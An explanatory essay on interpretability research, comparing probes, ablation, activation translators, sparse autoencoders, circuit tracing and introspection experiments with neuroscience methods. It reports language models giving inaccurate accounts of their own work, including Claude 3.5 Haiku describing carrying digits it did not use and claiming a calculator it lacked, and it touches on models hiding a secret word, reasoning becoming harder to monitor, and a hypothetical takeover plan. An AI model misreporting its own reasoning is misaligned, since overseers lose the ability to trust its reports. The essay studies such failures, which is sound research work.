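Ritchie and colleagues' objection to the decoder's dictum applies to probes too. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed that networks encode properties of language that their task doesn't require. Ivanova and colleagues describe one of the tests, in which the three researchers inserted a property at random into half of the inputs. Probes could still decode the property, even though a random property can't help with the task.

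Successful probing also doesn't show where in a network the relevant computation happens. If each layer gets its input only from the layer before, any information in a later layer must already be present in every earlier one, where a flexible enough probe could extract it. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina".

Restricting probes to weighted sums helps, as it does with brain decoders. But Ivanova and colleagues point out that most of the steps between layers in a language model aren't weighted sums. The next layer may therefore be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

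Research on single units has also repeated the history of neuroscience. Neuroscientists began with neurons that respond to faces or to lines at a particular angle, and later turned to patterns across many neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same progression in research on vision networks. Researchers found units that responded to recognisable objects, then discovered that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task. Some selective units do matter, because changing their activations changes the network's output, but selectivity alone doesn't show which ones.

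### Networks that compensate for damage

Ablation should be a better test of whether a network uses something, but other parts of the network can make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied it further in 2024 by ablating attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. According to Hu and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda found that later parts of the model partly compensated, by an amount that varied from one input to the next.

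Suppose parts A and B of a network can each produce the answer to 36 + 59, and B does so only when A's output is missing. Ablating A leaves the answer at 95, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that A plays no part in addition. Ablating B also changes nothing. Only ablating both would show that the network needs at least one of them.

This resembles the zebra finches' recovery from losing Nif, except that the birds' brains needed time to adjust. A network's weights don't change during an ablation experiment, so any compensation comes from connections that already exist and happens while the network is processing the same input. This compensation tends to make a part look less important than it is, and researchers can't avoid it by testing sooner.

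### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Before training, a neural network's weights are random, so it hasn't learned how to do any task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), named after the fMRI scan of a dead fish, collects evidence that popular interpretability methods can still produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

| Method | Purpose | Result on random networks |
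|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Highlight the parts of an input that matter most to the output | The maps can still look plausible |
| Probes | Detect information in activations | Accuracy can be surprisingly high |
| Sparse autoencoders | Break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once | Some features still look interpretable |
| Circuit discovery | Find a small part of the network that can do the task alone | Exhaustive searches of toy networks find several incompatible circuits |
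| Causal abstraction | Match the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of the network | A mathematical proof shows that existing methods can find a match |

In a small demonstration, Méloux and colleagues randomised the weights of BERT, an early language model from Google, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several activation patterns correlated significantly with whether a review was positive or negative, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

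The comparison with the salmon is slightly misleading, because a random network's activations really do depend on the input, unlike the signals from the salmon's brain. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" enter the network as different numbers and produce different numbers in later layers. The information the probe detects is therefore present, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned anything about film reviews.

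Méloux and colleagues propose testing each finding against random networks. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomised copies, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well as the trained network) ÷ (*B* + 1)

They tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 randomised copies each time.

- **Positive and negative reviews.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.
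- **Parts of speech.** Probes on BERT predicted whether a word was a noun, a verb and so on. Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies.
- **Locations.** Probes on another small language model predicted a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The team kept the trained model's embeddings, the numbers that first represent each word, and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings already contained some information about location, but the trained model's last layers contained significantly more than the randomised ones.

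The result for film reviews is weaker than it sounds because the test used only 20 random copies. The lowest possible *p* is therefore 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, so a layer passes the usual 5% threshold only if it beats all 20. If one copy does as well, *p* rises to 9.5%. A strict correction for testing BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 copies. The trained layers may therefore contain more information about reviews than this test could detect. Méloux and colleagues also found that the later layers' advantage over the random copies was growing.

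Other researchers now use similar controls. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports tests of 141 hypotheses about networks trained on biological data. About 40 looked at least somewhat positive. Roughly 27 of these survived a first comparison with a suitable control, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest one. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares the effect of changing a network's activations in a meaningful direction with the effects of changing them in a random direction and in a direction produced by running the whole analysis on shuffled labels. The shuffled labels were the harder test, because they show what the analysis can produce by itself.

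### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a very low bar. They think the deeper problem is that the data often fit several explanations equally well. In the example with parts A and B, one researcher could find a circuit containing only A, and another could find one containing only B. Both would produce 95, so both would pass the usual test.

Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure mistakes. The error of an explanation *e* is then

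*L*(*e*) = average over the questions *q* of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives to *q*)

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. The best explanation is the one with the smallest error. If several do about equally well, researchers should report that instead of picking one.

An explanation in which a network carries digits and one in which it looks up every answer in a table can both predict its answers to ordinary sums without error. Testing their predictions about ablating a particular unit as well might distinguish them, since blocking a carry should cause errors in every sum that needs it.

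This proposal makes it easier to see when two teams disagree because they asked different questions. It doesn't specify which questions to ask, and Méloux and colleagues call it tentative. It also can't identify the right explanation if nobody has thought of it.

### Translating activations into sentences

Some researchers now use one language model to describe the activations of another. They insert the activations into the describing model's input in place of a word and ask it a question about them. The output is much easier to read than a table of numbers, but, as with brain decoders that use language models, the describing model may supply content that didn't come from the activations.

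*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods, one with a trained translator and one with an untrained one. A typical task was to name a country's currency from the activations that the country's name had produced. With Llama, the trained translator was right 64% of the time on average and the untrained one 38%. But a model that saw only the original text also scored 64%. The team then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. On most of the tasks, answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as using the trained translator, so a translator could succeed by recovering the input text and then answering the question itself.

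The team also trained models on invented people, each with details such as a country and a favourite food. In one version, these details fitted stereotypes about the person's name, and the trained translator identified the favourite board game 42% of the time. When the team shuffled the details between people, its accuracy fell to 1%. Overall, the translations then matched the original, stereotyped details better than the ones the model had learned.

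In a third version, both the names and the details were made up, and both translators scored zero on everything. They still scored zero on a larger set of made-up people after the team trained the translating model on facts of the same kind. A linear probe averaged 25% on this set, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations contained some of the information.

### Better translators

These results don't rule out better translators. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a translator on about a million examples, including questions about a text and predictions of the words before or after it. They tested it on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word wasn't in the text, so reconstructing the text couldn't reveal it. The translator named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier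 method that examined the models' internals.

This is good evidence that a translator can extract something a model has learned, even though the translator's answers were wrong about four times out of five. They also come with no indication of which ones to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating a translator's confidence. The best was to list the possible answers in advance and have the translator score each one. Reverse inference from brain scans also works best with a short, complete list.

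Translators tend to do better on activations from a copy of the same model, which some researchers have taken as a sign that the model has special access to its own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that the copy represents information in the same way, whereas a different model needs an extra step to convert it. Tang and colleagues' brain decoders also failed on people they hadn't been trained on, for reasons unrelated to introspection.

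In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced a method that doesn't need a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original list of numbers *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

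The second model also lets researchers test a description by changing it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The descriptions of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and altered related words to match, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The change worked about half the time, with the next line typically ending in "mouse" or "house". Unlike a probe, this test shows that the description captured something that affects the output.

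But many details in the descriptions are false. A description of a text about Korean history might correctly identify the dynasty but name a source that the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than details, and to look for claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three openly available models and found that the problem got worse as the reconstructions improved. It also examined four translators that Anthropic had released, and found that 76% to 93% of their claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. For a text that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description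 listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

Yet another language model, given only one of these descriptions, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. A description can be informative despite its errors because training rewards any wording that helps with reconstruction, whether or not it is true. For example, "Ellzell" is the wrong name but may still help to reconstruct an activation produced by "Grizzell". The earlier percentages may also exaggerate the problem, since a correct claim about what the model is planning to write might have no support in the text so far.

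Lek and colleagues propose rewarding a description for narrowing the range of activations that could fit it, rather than for helping to reconstruct a single activation. In their tests, this kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in false claims. They acknowledge that the method could still reward false statements, because it doesn't check descriptions against the text.

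A good match can therefore be weak evidence that a description is good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better. Even an accurate description would mostly reveal content, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method can't currently show which algorithms a model uses.

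### From observation to mechanism

Hu and colleagues draw on the history of neuroscience to propose rules for using observations like these to explain a network's method. They start by warning that every result depends on how researchers measured it, and add five principles.

| Principle | Example from brains | Example from artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the choice of what to study, such as single units or whole layers, as a hypothesis | Decoders can still find information about a task in the prefrontal cortex without the neurons selective for it | Selective units are often unimportant for the task |
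| Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses | Object categories are decodable in many areas where they don't predict behaviour | Probes find properties that the task doesn't need |
| Distinguish whether a part matters from what it does | Silencing Nif disrupts a finch's song, but the song recovers after a lesion | Later parts compensate for ablated attention heads |
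| Work out how the parts depend on one another | Either side of a mouse's motor cortex can restore activity on the other | None given |
| Look for what stays the same across conditions, and then reconsider what to study | None given | An algorithm can persist while the units that carry it out change |

The mouse experiment shows how to identify parts that can replace each other. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex become active. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. These results suggest that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. The same comparison would identify parts A and B in the imaginary network that adds.

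The fifth principle is especially relevant to finding a method. Two networks might both add by carrying digits but use different units to do it. They would look unrelated if we listed only the units involved, but a description of the steps would show that they share a method.

The warnings about inference apply to networks as well as brains because they don't depend on what the system is made of. Other lessons transfer poorly. Researchers who study networks don't have to worry about blood flow or a volunteer's wandering mind, and the timing of an ablation matters much less than the timing of a lesion. Researchers can also make as many randomised copies of a network as their computing power allows, a control that neuroscientists can't run on a living brain.

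Hu and colleagues don't test whether following their principles leads to more accurate conclusions. Neuroscientists have known most of these distinctions for years and still can't say how a person adds 36 and 59, so the principles are more useful for exposing weak arguments than for finding the right answer. Someone could test them by giving researchers networks that programmers had built to use a particular method, and seeing whether those who used the principles identified the method more often.

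## Artificial neural networks: what full access changes

Researchers who study artificial networks make many of the same mistakes as neuroscientists, but they can catch them much more easily because they can record everything that happens in a network and change any part of it. This access has allowed them to trace how one language model adds 36 and 59, which nobody has done for a person.

### What researchers can do with a network

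| With a network, researchers can | With a human brain | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Read every activation and weight exactly | One voxel mixes the activity of many thousands of neurons, and nobody can measure all the synapses in a living person | Researchers can't put a failure down to noise or missing data |
| Repeat a run identically | Responses to the same sum vary from one trial to the next | Any change after an intervention comes from the intervention |
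| Change any part and then restore it | Lesions are permanent, and electrodes excite all the tissue around them | Researchers can test parts one at a time and in combination, on the same input |
| Make exact copies | Every brain is different | One test can't affect the results of another |
| Know the training data and the goal of training | Nobody has a full record of what a person has learned | Researchers can check whether a network met a sum during training, and train another network without it |

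Suppose a researcher runs 36 + 59 through a language model twice and switches off one unit the second time. As long as the model's words aren't sampled at random, switching off that unit causes every difference between the two runs. With fMRI, the same comparison would take many repetitions.

For the website *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers raised and then lowered the activation of each of a language model's 442,368 neurons, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In about 4% of the 884,736 replies, the model answered that it was someone or something other than an AI. By comparison, Parvizi needed ten years to test 1,537 sites in human brains. But a strong artificial push doesn't show what a neuron normally does, any more than a current in the brain does.

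Not everyone has this access. Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, and those that publish a model's weights often don't release its training data.

In some ways, networks are harder to study than brains. Anatomists can tell brain cells apart by their shape, chemistry and position, and find much the same regions in everyone. Before training, the units within a layer of a typical network are interchangeable, so a unit's position in the layer doesn't indicate what it will end up doing. Biologists can also ask how a circuit helped an animal survive, and compare it with circuits in related species. Knowing that a language model was trained to predict text does little to narrow down the methods it might use.

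Researchers also have less reason to expect familiar concepts in a language model than in a human brain. Two people who think about a bath have similar bodies and have probably both sat in one. A language model has learned about baths mainly from text and may group things in ways that no person would.

The microprocessor experiments showed that complete data don't explain a system by themselves. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* makes a similar point about neural networks: "We understand the math of the trained network exactly", but not why that math leads to the behaviour we see.

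### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing part of what happens between a language model's input and its output. The researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the year before, and one of their examples was the sum 36 + 59.

Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons that processes the information at each word. The blocks are hard to follow because so many neurons are active at once. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a substitute for the blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder, with units that are mostly inactive. Each unit, or feature, tends to respond to something a person can recognise.

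To find out what the features respond to in arithmetic, the team ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through the model. They plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in either order, appears as a regular pattern of 200 points.

The team then worked backwards from the answer, 95, calculating how much each active feature contributed to later ones. They found that the model computes the rough size of the answer and its last digit in parallel.

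| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | It is near 57 | It ends in 9 |
| Combining the numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| Partial result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Of the methods in the table for 36 + 59, this most resembles estimating and correcting, except that the model does both parts at once. Like many people, it has memorised the sums of single digits, but the trace contains no step that carries a 1.

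Wrong answers alone might not have revealed this. If the rough estimate had been 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is also the answer a person gets by forgetting to carry.

The trace comes from a substitute for the model's neurons, so the team also had to test it by intervening in the model itself. In one test, the model had to fill in the year for volume 36 of the journal Polymer. The journal began in 1960, so the correct year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active during this task, and suppressing it changed the model's prediction. When the team replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, whose sum ends in 8, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

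This is strong evidence because the researchers first said what the feature does and then correctly predicted the error a specific change would cause. The test also shows that the model uses the feature for addition in general, since nothing in the reference looks like a sum.

The account is still incomplete. The substitute only approximates the real neurons, and the trace doesn't explain what determines which words the attention heads draw on. The trace can also miss features that matter because they stay inactive. The team doesn't know exactly how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition, and other models may add differently.

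The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the calculation again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had described the schoolbook method while using another. According to the researchers, a language model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do sums by a separate process.

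*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simplified the tracing by using a model's own neurons instead of learned features. The resulting circuits were as sparse as those traced through the most popular kind of learned feature, so researchers may not need learned features at all.

### Learned features and why they are not unique

Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. Many appeared to respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who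 looked only at neuron 1 would find it active for both cats and chairs.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate such combinations. It converts a list of activations *x* into a longer list of features *f*, and then uses the features to rebuild the activations:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training adjusts the weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constants *b*₁ and *b*₂ to minimise

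‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the features)

The squared distance is small when the rebuilt activations are accurate, and the penalty keeps most features at zero. The transcoder in the addition study works similarly, but it predicts the output of the blocks of neurons.

Different sets of features can do this about equally well. For a text about a dog in a bath, one autoencoder might use a feature for dogs and another for baths, while an autoencoder with more features might use a single feature for dogs being washed. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the decomposition isn't unique. Separately trained autoencoders may learn different individual features, although the features as a group can still cover much the same range of activation patterns.

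The labels researchers give to features can also be misleading. *God Help Us* recounts that different teams mapped the same model and reported different results. A feature that researchers labelled "God" might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even on text with no logical connection to God.

These problems weaken the claim that a model has a particular concept simply because an autoencoder found a feature for it. They don't invalidate the experiment with the journal. Replacing one feature with another changed the year as predicted, and would have done so even if another autoencoder had divided up the activations differently.

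### The case for single neurons

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata had helped establish the view that single neurons respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes reduce its response.

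Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Much of the remaining difficulty, on this account, comes from neurons that start to detect related things as they learn. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

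Each neuron in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, has two "poles" because its positive and negative activations can do different things. Cammarata preliminarily estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while researchers don't yet understand the other 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

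The two figures aren't comparable, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from that model. The margin of error for a sample that size is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the increase. Better tools may explain much of it, but a looser standard for what counts as one meaning may too.

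Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on where researchers draw that line and on whether they count weak activations. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's line is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Researchers can avoid the argument about meanings by testing whether a description of a neuron predicts what the neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this with a newer Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given a short description of a neuron, another language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Its simulations of the neuron's strong activations also repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Weak activations matter less, since switching off the weakest 92.2% in each run raised the Qwen model's prediction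 error by only 2.9%.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would still do well against random passages, because few of them are about tornadoes. testingthewaters (2026) also argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of test data matters, since one reason to study models is to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations.

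Another approach is to look at what a neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from an Anthropic fellowship programme, describe a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower test than Cammarata's, because a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions and still pass.

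Single neurons can also be used to detect harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they generally did so better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Brain cells may be less specialised. UA.News' *Most neurons in the mouse cortex found to be versatile* reports on recordings from 43 areas of the mouse cortex, where most neurons could respond to several kinds of information. Specialised neurons were more common in areas that first receive signals from the senses. But these researchers didn't measure the same thing as Cammarata, and all the mice were doing the same task, so the contrast is only suggestive.

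There is now good evidence that neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers thought in 2023. But Nanda doubts that describing them one by one can guarantee a complete understanding of the network. In Nanda's example, a neuron that detects pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires along with a neuron for socks. Similarly, someone studying how a model adds might know that one unit responds to numbers near 60 and another to numbers ending in 9, but they would still have to trace how the units interact to discover the two parallel paths.

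### Planting a concept and asking about it

Language models can sometimes report correctly on their own activations, although Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of its arithmetic. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, first released in 2025, that tested this by inserting a concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected one.

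To get the activation pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey asked the model to talk about dust, recorded its activations and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern while it answered. Knowing which concept was there let Lindsey check the model's answer.

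When researchers planted a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, meaning that it reported a planted thought before mentioning the word, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing planted. A report was therefore good evidence of a planted concept, but a denial was only weak evidence against one. If researchers planted a concept in half of all trials and every failure counted as a denial, a denial would lower the probability that one had been planted only from 50% to 44% (0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5)).

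Lindsey tested some more mundane explanations. Planting a concept might make the model more likely to say yes to any question, but it didn't do so on unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The planted pattern might also make the model more likely to mention the word, and saying "yes" would be the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey told the model it could name any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected the planted thought in 18% of 50 trials.

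In one of the odd failures, Lindsey planted "ocean" and the model wrote that it detected nothing, then added that the ocean remained calm. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected a planted thought and named the right concept. The model may have made up other details, such as its description of one planted thought as "overly intense".

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before that answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its reply therefore depended partly on those earlier activations. The experiment also shows that researchers can make a model claim an intention it never had, much as people in the choice-blindness experiment defended a choice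 they hadn't made.

Follow-up studies have found the same ability in other models, along with more ways for it to fail. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports tests of 500 concepts with 100 trials each. The average detection rate was 38.2%, but 55 concepts were detected in at least 90% of trials and 63 were never detected. Concrete, distinctive things such as garlic and scorpions were detected often, while irony, karma and pillows were never detected. Claude Opus 4.1 had done best with abstract nouns such as "justice", so there may be no general rule about which concepts a model can detect.

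The wording of the question also matters. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, numbering the trials from 1 to 10 produced no false alarms, but calling a trial "Trial 30" reliably made the model report apples. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes tests of Llama-3.3-70B with 24 kinds of prompt. Accuracy reached 75.2% with one of them. Adding a document that encouraged introspection cut it to 37.9%, mainly because false alarms rose to 97%.

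A more basic objection is that a model may detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama models detected many planted concepts, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials. But they often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. If this is right, a model's report that something is unusual deserves more trust than its description of what is unusual. The models sometimes named the correct concept, however, so their reports had some content.

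### Checking a report against the mechanism

The advantage of a network is that researchers can check its reports about itself. They can check a report of what it is representing by planting the content themselves, and a report of how it reached an answer by tracing the calculation.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's report about carrying failed this check, but the test was hard because the model had answered 36 + 59 in one word and had no written steps to look back on. People are also unreliable when they report on steps they never attended to.

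When a model does write out its steps, a trace can help show whether it used them. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that it found the square root of 64, as it had written. For the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the trace suggests that it guessed. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record, because leading models increasingly solve hard problems without it, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

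A trace can also be wrong. If Claude 3.5 Haiku carries digits in a way that the features fail to represent, its account of the sum was partly right. Researchers could look for a hidden carry by comparing 36 + 59 with 36 + 52, changing the activations that differ, and checking whether the answer drops by exactly ten. They could repeat this on thousands of sums with the same model, whereas Ashkenazi and Najjar had little besides response time to check a student's report of carrying a 1.
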